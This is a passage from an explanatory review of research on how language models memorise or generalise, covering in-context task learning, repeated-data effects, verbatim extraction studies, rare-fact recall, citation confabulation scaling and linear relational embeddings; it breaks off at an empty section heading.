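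ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X and y contain the inputs and outputs so far, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression stores nothing about any particular task and is the best possible method for new ones. In the terms used here, the list is item-specific storage and ridge regression is shared.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved as if they used the list of those tasks, and did poorly on new ones. With more tasks they moved towards ridge regression, even though using the list would have given a lower training loss. Every model in this comparison trained on 128 million sequences, so greater variety also meant less repetition, from about 2 million sequences per task with 64 tasks to about 3,900 with 32,768.

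The researchers then separated the two by changing the number of sequences per task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. They found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More sequences per task moved the model closer to the list when the number of tasks was below this threshold, and closer to ridge regression when it was above.

This experiment properly tests the weak form of the hypothesis because only the count changes. The weak form holds above the threshold, but below it a higher count made models rely more on item-specific storage, the opposite of what the weak form predicts. The 5,000 pairs in the OLMo runs may have been varied enough to be above a similar threshold. However, the sequences for a task in this experiment were never exact copies, since their inputs and noise were new each time.

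Raventós and colleagues also found that models with more layers or wider embeddings needed more tasks before they generalised, and that stronger weight decay reduced the number needed. The effect of model size agrees with the earlier prediction that larger networks have a higher break-even point.

Smaller transformers had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. Those trained on up to about 1,000 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The number of training steps before this turn grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks delayed it about threefold. Above the threshold, models kept approaching ridge regression throughout a run of 2 million steps.

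### Why more variety favours the general method

Limited capacity is the obvious explanation, since a network cannot store a long enough list. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested this idea with a simpler task in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They randomly assigned one of two labels to each of K random items. Each sequence shows 100 labelled items and then repeats one of them without its label, which the network has to supply. The network can either recall the label from training or copy it from the item's earlier appearance in the sequence.

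The test for copying used new items, and the test for recall used familiar items that did not appear earlier in the sequence. The small transformer relied on recall when K was well below 10,000 and on copying when it was well above. Near 10,000, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up using either recall or copying, and seldom a mixture.

Nguyen and Reddy explain this as a race. In a simplified version of the network, one part recalls labels, another copies them, and the network adds the two predictions. Copying depends on β, which sets how sharply the network attends to the matching item, and on w, the weight it gives to that item's label. (This w is a single number, unrelated to the task lists above.) Early in training, they grow as

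dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)we^β

where N is the number of labelled items in the sequence, and c₂ is between 0 and 1. The important quantity is c₁, the average probability that recall alone gives to the wrong label. It starts at about 0.5. If recall reaches 99% confidence in the right labels, c₁ falls to 0.01, and copying develops about 50 times more slowly than it would have at the start.

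When K is small, recall soon removes nearly all of the error, and the network never learns to copy. Recall takes longer when K is large, so copying appears first. Recall then slows but doesn't stop. With very long training, copying can fade, at least when the training penalises large weights more heavily in the part of the network that copies. This resembles the race that Song and Ye found on modular division.

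Nguyen and Reddy note that whether a model memorises or generalises depends on how quickly each solution forms in some architectures, and on the model's capacity in others. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) combines these explanations using two thresholds. The lower threshold depends on speed, because memorisation slows as the data become more varied while the general circuit takes about the same time to form. The paper uses the two thresholds to explain why the transition appears to depend on speed in some experiments and on limited capacity in others.

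*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains the transition as a trade-off between how well each solution fits the training data and how complex it is. The list fits the training tasks better but grows with every new task, while ridge regression stays the same size. This is the earlier description-length comparison, applied to tasks instead of facts.

Under a simple trade-off of this kind, every additional training sequence adds to the list's advantage in fit, while the difference in complexity stays the same. With enough data, models should therefore use the list for any number of tasks, as long as the network has room for it. Raventós and colleagues saw the opposite above their threshold, where models moved away from the list. Their runs may have been too short for models to adopt the list, or the list may have been too large for the network. The higher thresholds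 in larger networks don't show which explanation is right, because larger networks have more room and also tend to memorise faster.

### Damage from repeated text

Repetition can also harm shared mechanisms, which a model uses across many different texts. According to *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), repeating a small part of the training text many times damages a language model's induction heads and its ability to copy from its context. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It works on almost any text, including text the model has never encountered.

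Nguyen and Reddy's equations suggest one reason, which is that copying can do little to reduce the error on a passage the model can already recite. But this can't be the full explanation when most of the text is new, because copying would still help on the new text. Memorised passages may also compete with copying for space in the model. In Jermyn's toy networks, each repeated example displaced a feature.

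More recent work has measured the overall loss when a model trains on the same dataset several times. It starts from a standard scaling law,

L = E + A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ

which predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters P and training tokens D. The other letters are constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits this law to models trained for one pass, and then applies it to models trained for several passes as though every repeated token were new. The actual loss was higher than predicted, and the gap grew more than proportionally with the number of repeats. It grew fastest in larger models and in those with less unique text. In the paper's revised law, repeated tokens still help as additional training data, but they also carry an increasing penalty for overfitting.

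Larger models were better at learning a rare rule in the OLMo runs, but here repetition harmed them more. Both results would follow if larger models retain more of what they train on, whether isolated examples or evidence for a rule. The loss alone does not show whether copying suffered more than other abilities.

### Why a high likelihood is not evidence of memorisation

Researchers often infer memorisation from the probability that a model gives to a passage, but this can be high either because the model has stored the passage or because the wording is easy to predict. "Thank you for your time" would be probable even if that exact sentence never appeared in the training data, while a phone number would not.

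The problem affects an experiment on frequency by Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*. They trained models with a mixture of two losses:

(1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss multiplies the model's scores for possible next tokens by ten before converting them into probabilities. This penalises the model heavily when it scores a wrong token above the correct one. Zhang and Emami call α the memorisation pressure. They sorted passages from the training corpus into three equal groups by frequency, gave GPT-2 Small the first 32 tokens of each passage, and measured the negative log-likelihood of the next 16. Lower values mean the model assigned the true continuation a higher probability.

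| Frequency group | α = 0 | α = 0.8 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

Rare passages were the least probable at first and improved the most under pressure, but they were still less probable than the other groups. Zhang and Emami conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorise. However, the middle-frequency group was the most probable at both settings, so probability did not rise steadily with frequency.

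The definition of the groups is a bigger problem. Zhang and Emami ranked passages by the average frequency of their tokens, not by how often the passage itself occurred. A sentence of common words could be in the top group even if it appeared once, and a licence full of legal terms could be in a lower group despite thousands of copies. Common words are easier to predict anyway, so without unseen passages from the same three groups for comparison, the difference between the groups may come entirely from predictability.

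Their multiple-choice test does include such a comparison. They inserted some questions and answers into training repeatedly and held out the rest. On one set of science questions, raising α from 0 to 0.6 increased GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 63.5% to 73.2% on the inserted questions, but only from 63.2% to 64.8% on the held-out ones. Raising α therefore mainly affected what the model had trained on repeatedly, which is good evidence of memorisation but gives no information about the three frequency groups.

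An invented language allows a more exact test, because the experimenters know how predictable each string should be. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, used a language of 60 tokens, divided into six categories of ten. Every grammatical string has six tokens, with five of the categories in a fixed order and a token from the sixth at either the beginning or the end. A model that knows nothing and guesses uniformly needs

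6 log₂ 60 ≈ 35.44 bits

to encode a string. One that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in its training data, needs

1 + 6 log₂ 10 ≈ 20.93 bits

The extra bit records which end the sixth category is at. A model can get from 35.44 bits to 20.93 without memorising any particular string. If it encodes its training strings in fewer than 20.93 bits on average, the difference must come from information it has stored about individual strings.

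Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers for a million steps. At first, the loss on training strings and on held-out strings fell together towards 20.93 bits, so the models learned the categories before they memorised much. Both losses stayed near that level in the smallest model. In the two larger models, training loss then fell below it while held-out loss rose, and the gap was widest in the largest model.

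They looked for the same change in models trained on another invented language, in which tokens of category M always precede tokens of category N, and P tokens always precede Q tokens. They drew a line through the embedding space from the average M token to the average P token, and gave the models artificial tokens with embeddings along that line. After 300 steps, the largest of these models predicted N for points near the M end and Q for points near the P end, as expected if it had learned the categories as regions of the space. After hundreds of thousands of steps, it gave N very little probability even at the centre of the M tokens. It still did fairly well on real tokens, but its predictions for points between them no longer matched the category.

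Each pair of tokens occurred only once in this dataset, so it was highly varied. Repeated passes through it still gradually erased the shared categories, though only partly in a model with a quarter as many dimensions. This loss matches the fading of the general solution in Nguyen and Reddy's network and conflicts with what Raventós and colleagues saw above their threshold.

Wang and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to Morris and colleagues' view that models memorise until they reach capacity and only then generalise, but the two may be compatible. Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed individual models over time. A model with spare capacity could generalise early and memorise later, while one with too much data to memorise would never reach the memorisation stage.

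### Repetition against variety

The table below sorts the findings by how many distinct versions of a pattern the training data contain and how often the model trains on each version. "Low" and "high" are relative to each experiment. Facts and rules have separate entries because a model has to memorise a fact that it can't infer from anything else, however varied the wording.

| | Low variety | High variety |
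|---|---|---|
| Low repetition | Facts: almost nothing stored, as with the 100 million junk biographies (Allen-Zhu and Li). Rules: not tested in these experiments. | Facts: item-specific storage, retrievable by name (Allen-Zhu and Li). Rules: a shared method that works on new tasks (Raventós and colleagues; Nguyen and Reddy). |
| High repetition | Facts: item-specific storage tied to one passage, unless the model also trains on varied text about similar facts (Allen-Zhu and Li). Rules: a stored list of the training tasks (Raventós and colleagues). | Facts: item-specific storage, retrievable by name (Allen-Zhu and Li). Rules: a shared method, which further training strengthened in one study (Raventós and colleagues) and which gave way to item-specific storage in larger models in another (Wang and colleagues). |

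## What trained models reproduce: rare facts and verbatim text

Most of the experiments described so far used invented rules, facts and tasks so that researchers could control how often each one occurred. Researchers have less control over ordinary text, and studies of models trained on it have produced two findings that seem to contradict each other. The models are bad at recalling rare facts, such as the name of a small town's mayor, but they also memorise rare sequences, such as a line of Japanese in a mostly English dataset.

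Most of the contradiction comes from two meanings of "rare". Text that models recite is often unusual in content, but the model has usually trained on the same sequence of tokens many times, whereas it has seldom trained on a rare fact at all. The rest of the contradiction arises because researchers measure memorisation differently. Some measure the probability a model assigns to a passage, and others measure how much training on the passage raised that probability.

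### Counting the documents behind a fact

The best-known evidence on rare facts comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who counted the training documents that could have taught a model each answer. They used entity linking, in which a program finds the people, places and things mentioned in a text and matches each one to a database entry. Searching for a question's wording would have missed most of the relevant documents, because a document can state a fact in any words. They ran the program over about 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the trivia question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents linked to both Dante Alighieri and Florence.

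The count is rough. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information but not enough, and 40% mentioned both entities but contained nothing relevant.

Even so, the count of relevant documents predicted accuracy well. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. Accuracy also increased with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version.

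Counting only the documents that mention the question's entity, or only those that mention the answer's, predicted accuracy less well. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. A model can therefore be trained on many documents about a town and many about a person without learning that the person is the town's mayor.

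Two comparisons suggest that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. When the researchers put the right paragraph in the prompt, models were also most accurate on those questions.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested for causation by retraining a model. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model could seldom answer those either.

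The documents therefore help a model answer. But the experiment compared having all of them with having none, so it can't show how much each additional document adds. It also doesn't separate copies from new wordings, which had very different effects in the biography experiments.

In the same paper, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. By extending this trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who had the background text, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Either figure is thousands of times larger than any model they tested. Results from 2026 suggest that the forecast was too pessimistic, at least for facts that appear in Wikipedia.

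### Model size and topic frequency in one formula

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged in breadth from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works.

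The models produced 8,913 references. SourceVerify, an automated service, compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each one with scholarly databases, and a separate language model judged its relevance. Multiplying the two scores gives a quality score between 0 and 1.

The researchers fitted their formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

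quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The table shows the formula's predictions.

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
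| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

According to the formula, ten times as many works on a topic improve the result about as much as doubling the model size. The formula explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and model size alone accounts for 42 of those 60 percentage points. Within a single model family, it explains between 74% and 94% of the variance, although two of the four families had only three models each. Of the 38 models, 37 did better on topics with more published works.

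The number of works on a topic is an imperfect proxy for frequency in training data. A model asked about climate change can name the ten most famous papers out of 1.2 million, while one asked about rural school dropout has to name almost a third of everything OpenAlex lists. Scores could therefore be lower on narrow topics partly because there are fewer right answers. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy mixes how often facts recur with how many there are, and that letting models choose their references favours the best-known ones.

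A second test looked at how often the correctly recalled papers had been cited. If frequency determines which papers a model can recall, larger models should also recall less-cited papers. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. But these medians combine all topics, so part of the drop may come from larger models succeeding on narrow topics, where papers have fewer citations.

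The study's lead author co-founded SourceVerify. The other four authors checked its verdicts by hand, and the verdicts matched 94.4% of their ratings. SourceVerify sometimes failed to confirm a real paper but never confirmed a fabricated one.

### Signal and interference

The formula comes from an account based on superposition. Suppose that each concept i has a direction vᵢ in a space of N dimensions. Reading concept i then gives

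rᵢ = vᵢ·vᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ

where the sum runs over every other concept. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. Two random directions in N dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√N, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Smith and colleagues treat this as the noise level. They assume that a concept's signal grows as a power of its frequency f, so the model recalls the concept when

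fᵇ > 1/√N

If b is 1, a model with four times as many dimensions has half the noise and can recall concepts that appear half as often. The fitted formula has the same kind of trade-off between size and frequency.

Smith and colleagues describe their results as consistent with this account but do not claim to have derived the formula from it. They had to assume that signal strength, usable dimensions and concept frequency each follow a power law, and they could measure only the combined effect of those three laws. They chose the sigmoid because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, and other curves might fit as well. They did not examine the models' activations, so they have no direct evidence that the directions of rare facts overlap or that overlap causes the errors.

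Other explanations predict the same trend. In the linear network from the OLMo study, larger models also learn rarer patterns, even though the network's features do not overlap. Another problem is that the noise term adds up overlaps with all stored concepts, whereas in the toy models a feature causes interference only when it is active. Smith and colleagues note that real interference would depend on how many competing concepts are active, but their formula leaves this out.

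Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters used the surname "Smith" in its references on all 24 topics. These models had learned what a citation looks like, a pattern shared by millions of references, and some very common names, but they had stored few of the individual papers. This fits the weak form of the hypothesis for frequent patterns, but it conflicts with the idea that models memorise what is rare, because these small models mostly failed to learn the rare items.

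DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far above the sizes of the 16 models used to fit the formula.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

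Frequency also affects whether a model uses a fact it has stored. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make almost 63,000 prompts, and counted how often each name appeared in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models.

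The more often a country's name appeared, the more likely the models were to give its real capital. They were less likely to repeat the false city when its name was common, such as Beijing, than when it was uncommon, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the real capital more often, first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones as size increased. A model may therefore have stored a rare fact and still give another answer when the prompt contains a competing answer.

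Yu and colleagues traced part of this choice to individual attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, one head made the stored answer more likely. When the researchers multiplied its contribution by −0.7, the model gave the false city 88% of the time and the real one 4%. The model has to store each capital separately because each is an arbitrary fact, but this head helps retrieve many of them, much as the biography models used one method to look up facts by name. Yu and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not generalise well.

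### Extracting text word for word

Research on verbatim text began largely because of concerns about privacy and copyright. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with k tokens of context if a model produces it exactly when given the k tokens that precede it in the training data. The model must pick its most probable next token at every step. For example, if "My phone number is" precedes a number in the training data, the model would have to complete the phrase with that number.

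"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. Heavily repeated text is a small part of the Pile, so the study oversampled it, choosing about 500,000 sequences with a similar number at each level of repetition. Each model was given the start of a sequence and had to produce the last 50 tokens.

The share of extractable sequences rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. It also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, and sequences with only a few copies were rarely extractable. Longer prompts also increased the share. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences given 50 tokens of context and 65% given 450.

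To test how much of this text was merely predictable, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of what GPT-Neo reproduced must therefore have come from its particular training data, although GPT-2's correct completions show that exact reproduction alone does not prove this. The frequency groups in *Memory Dial* had no such comparison.

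These percentages describe a sample with many repeated sequences. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model could complete 7% of 1,000-token sequences, and GPT-2 could complete 2%. Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 1% of the Pile can be extracted from the largest model but not from GPT-2. They also report that text inserted only once was rarely memorised, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rarity itself causes memorisation.

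Removing duplicates reduced memorisation, as expected. Among sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in C4, a model trained on the original dataset memorised 3.6%, and one trained on a version without exact duplicates memorised 1.2%. This is better evidence that duplication causes memorisation than a correlation across different texts, because the sequences are the same in both cases.

The number of copies does not fully explain which sequences are memorised. In T5, a family of models that fill in missing pieces of text, sequences with 138 to 158 copies were memorised more often than those with 159 to 196. The less frequent group consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict. Some sequences with thousands of copies also failed the memorisation test, often because the model got a few unimportant characters wrong despite evidently having stored most of the passage.

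### Text that a model can rebuild from a pattern

Prashanth and colleagues distinguish between recitation of text copied many times, reconstruction of predictable text, and recollection of the rest. The predictable sequences that GPT-2 completed resemble reconstruction.

Across Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, recitation made up most of the memorised text. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Reconstruction hardly increased. Even the smallest model could continue repeating and counting patterns nearly as well as the largest, presumably because such patterns are common, varied and simple. With their extra capacity, larger models reproduced more individual passages, including ones with few copies.

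A reconstructed sequence is therefore evidence of a shared feature, even though a verbatim test counts it as memorised. Morris and colleagues observed an extreme case in experiments on deduplicated web text. They tested whether models could complete passages from the training set and passages outside it. As the training set grew, success on the training passages fell until it almost exactly equalled success on the others. At that point, generalisation accounted for all the training text the models could still reproduce.

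The effect of repetition also differed by category. Among sequences with five or fewer duplicates, each additional copy made memorisation more likely. Above five, the number of copies had little effect, which seems to conflict with the steady rise that Carlini and colleagues saw up to 900 copies. The difference may be because Prashanth and colleagues' statistical model also included the probability the language model assigned to the text. Repeated training raises that probability, so it may account for much of the effect of additional copies.

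They also found that an unpredictable opening makes a passage more likely to be recited or recollected. A distinctive opening probably occurs before only one continuation, so it identifies the stored text, whereas an opening like "Thank you for your" has too many possible continuations to identify a particular passage.

Sequences with few copies in the training data were more likely to be reproduced exactly if none of their tokens were rare. But Morris and colleagues report that the passages with the rarest words are the most memorised.

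### How much a model knows about one passage

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits, as the space that a trained model saves when compressing a passage. An accurate model can encode text more compactly, since a passage with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. To exclude general knowledge, they compare the trained model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. Unintended memorisation is the additional saving from having the trained model as well:

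memorised bits = log₂(1/p_ref) − log₂(1/max(p_ref, p_model))

Here p_ref and p_model are the probabilities that the reference and the trained model assign to the passage. The score is zero if the reference predicts the passage at least as well as the trained model does. A training example that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰ should therefore score low if the reference can do the arithmetic.

As the researchers trained models on more random strings, this saving stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which is their estimate of capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no additional data.

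One study scored passages of real text by the average rarity of their words, using TF-IDF, a standard measure. In a model with 20 million parameters, trained on more English text than it could memorise, passages with rarer words had higher unintended memorisation. The passage with the rarest words, a line of Japanese, had the third-highest memorisation, and the model could reproduce the whole line from its first token. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised passages contained text in other languages.

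Each passage occurred only once in the dataset, but the model went through the dataset many times, so this does not show memorisation after a single exposure. For the random strings, Morris and colleagues report a million training steps with 2,048 sequences in each. If they kept those settings for text, a model trained on 65,536 passages would have processed each one about 31,000 times. The Japanese line was very unusual among the passages, yet the model trained on it far more often than a language model normally trains on a rare sentence.

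Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, obtained a similar ranking with a different comparison. They trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. They scored each document by how much more accurately models trained on it predicted its tokens than models not trained on it did. This score extends Feldman's measure to language models.

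A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, and tables and multilingual pages also scored high. Two nearly identical articles about stock options scored about 0.04. Documents with more near-duplicates generally had lower scores, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that verbatim extraction increased with duplication.

As with the much-copied licence under Feldman's measure, the reason is that a model trained without one particular copy of a document may still have trained on another. If the full collection has ten copies, this happens more than 90% of the time.

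Rarity raised the score only up to a point. Documents of intermediate difficulty scored highest. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because models failed to predict them even after training on them 60 times.

### Why the two findings are compatible

The invented numbers below show how the same model can appear to memorise different passages under different measures. All four passages have the same number of tokens.

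| Passage | Bits under the reference model | Bits under the trained model | Unintended memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Ordinary news sentence | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| Sentence naming the small-town mayor | 135 | 130 | 5 |
| Line of Japanese | 400 | 180 | 220 |

The Japanese text has the lowest raw likelihood but by far the highest unintended memorisation, while the licence has the highest likelihood and the lowest unintended memorisation. A verbatim test would probably find only the licence, because the model still needs 180 bits to specify the Japanese text.

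The licence has a low score because the reference model has memorised it too. A low score therefore does not mean that a model has not stored that specific passage. The measure also has a ceiling, because a model cannot save more bits than the reference needs. The licence could never score above 8, while the Japanese could score up to 400. This partly explains the correlation with rare words, since unfamiliar text contains more to memorise.

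This also helps explain why the two studies disagree about rare words. In Prashanth and colleagues' test, a passage fails if the model gets a single token wrong, so rare tokens lower the success rate. Morris and colleagues add up savings over the whole passage, and a rare token can add a large saving even if the model never ranks it first. Their model was also probably trained on each passage thousands of times, whereas Pythia was trained on most of its text about once.

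Tests of facts and tests of verbatim text also differ in how much help they give the model. A verbatim test supplies the exact preceding words, sometimes hundreds of them, whereas a question about a town's mayor supplies only the town's name in a new sentence. In the biography experiments, models that could recite nearly every fact failed most questions about the same facts. Many of the texts that models recite would probably be no easier to retrieve through a question than those facts were.

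The two lines of research show the same main trend once exposures and test conditions are taken into account. More relevant documents make a fact easier to retrieve, and more copies make a text easier to extract. In ordinary training, where the model sees most text once or a few times, neither kind of test can usually detect an item with very few exposures. There are exceptions, and the results on recollection show that larger models have more of them. But the claim that models memorise rare things holds best when the item is of a rare kind but is itself repeated in the training data.

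The extraction results also support the licence text as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis. Models were more likely to recite a passage when the training data contained more copies of it, and there was no sign that they generalised from it.

### Facts that are stored but hard to retrieve

A wrong answer can mean a model never stored a fact or that it failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it continue the text or answer a question about the next fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two asked for the answer and two worked backwards from it, with different wording within each pair.

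GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed the storage test for 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer immediately. The difference between popular and obscure facts was only a few percentage points in the storage test, but often more than 25 points in the recall test. When models could work through intermediate steps before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. If this is right, the relation that Kandpal and colleagues found between document counts and accuracy may, in newer models, mostly reflect how easily a model can recall a fact it has stored.

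However, a model passes the storage test if it succeeds on either of two tasks, but passes the recall test only if it succeeds on all four questions. Suppose a model had a 98% chance of passing any one task or question about a popular fact and a 90% chance for an obscure one, with all outcomes independent. It would pass the storage test for nearly 100% of popular facts and 99% of obscure ones, but the recall test for 92% of popular facts and 66% of obscure ones. Real outcomes are not independent, so the scoring should have a smaller effect than this, but it could still explain part of the reported gap.

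Other evidence in the study does not depend on that difference. Models struggled to answer the backward questions but recognised the right answers to them just as well in a multiple-choice test. The facts also all came from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training data and many other sites copy, so the results are weaker evidence of how models handle a mayor whose name appears only in a few local news reports.

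Verbatim tests can also miss stored information. The same GPT-Neo model could complete some sequences from a 450-token prompt but not from a 50-token one. Morris and colleagues tested whether a model's loss could distinguish training passages from new ones. In some cases the test scored 0.97 out of 1, because the model had learned to give the training passages a higher probability, even though it could not complete any of them.

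Successful retrieval does not establish how a model stores a text, because different arrangements inside a network can produce the same output. A model could keep the licence text in a dedicated direction or in one that overlaps thousands of others. Either way, it would recite the text correctly as long as the interference was too weak to change the most probable token at any step.

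## Evidence from activations: which concepts get a direction of their own

Different internal arrangements can produce the same output, so some researchers look for a concept's direction in the model's activations. If the hypothesis is right, frequent patterns should have directions that the model reuses across many examples, while rare patterns should have no such directions or have ones that are crowded together. Researchers do find clear directions more often for frequent concepts. However, the most common method of finding them also works better for frequent concepts, so it can miss a rare concept's direction.

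### One map for a whole relation

To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to get from France to Paris. It might do this differently for each country, or it might use one operation that takes any country to its capital. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, investigated whether a single operation is more likely when the facts are frequent. They looked for linear relational embeddings, which are formulas of the form

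o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the model's activations at the subject's name in a middle layer, and o is the last layer's activations, from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W and the list of numbers b are the same for every subject in the relation. Many non-linear layers lie between s and o, so nothing guarantees that one W and one b will suit all the subjects. The researchers estimated them in three steps, following a method by Hernandez and colleagues:

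1. They gave the model a few completed examples of the relation and then an unfinished one, such as "Miles Davis plays the".
2. They calculated the Jacobian J, a matrix of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly.
3. They did this for eight subjects, averaged the Jacobians to get W, and averaged o − Js to get b.

Such a map could reproduce the model's answers without resembling what the model does. The causality score tests this by using the map backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers take o′ from a guitarist such as Cat Stevens and calculate

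s′ = s + W⁺(o′ − o)

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. They put s′ into the model in place of s and let the remaining layers run as usual. The causality score is the proportion of such edits that change the answer to the intended one. A simpler score, faithfulness, checks only whether Ws + b predicts the same token as the model. Merullo and colleagues relied on it less because a model early in training can score highly by predicting the same token nearly every time.

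A high causality score is evidence of a shared feature, because one W works for many musicians, including ones outside the eight used to estimate it. W is the same for every musician, so whatever distinguishes a trumpeter from a guitarist must already be in s. The model has therefore stored each person's instrument separately and shares only the step that reads it out, as in the biography experiments.

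Merullo and colleagues also found that the map works about as well when they estimate it from examples the model gets wrong. This suggests that the map captures the relation as a whole, not just the facts the model gets right.

### Counting co-occurrences during training

The study covered 24 factual relations, such as a country's capital, a person's mother and a star's constellation, with about 10,000 distinct subjects and objects. It used OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion.

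OLMo's developers published the exact order of its training data, so the researchers could count what each model had trained on at any point. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, which is a fixed-length stretch of text. Searching about 2 trillion tokens took roughly a day on 900 processors and gave counts for eight stages of training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. For GPT-J, they had to count within whole documents. This slightly overestimates co-occurrences because a document can be longer than a training sequence, but the two methods agreed closely on OLMo's data.

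Across relations and stages, causality correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern in models' answers.

Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality is above 0.9. In OLMo-7B, relations were consistently this linear once their subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The higher threshold for the smaller OLMo model fits the finding that only larger OLMo models learned inserted rules at low frequencies. But Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

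The thresholds applied throughout training. Some relations were already linear after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of training. Only very common relations can be linear this early, because a relation that averages 1,000 co-occurrences by then will average nearly 50,000 by the end if it continues at the same rate. A model apparently doesn't need a long training run to represent a relation linearly, as long as it has trained on enough examples of that relation.

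### Averages and exceptions

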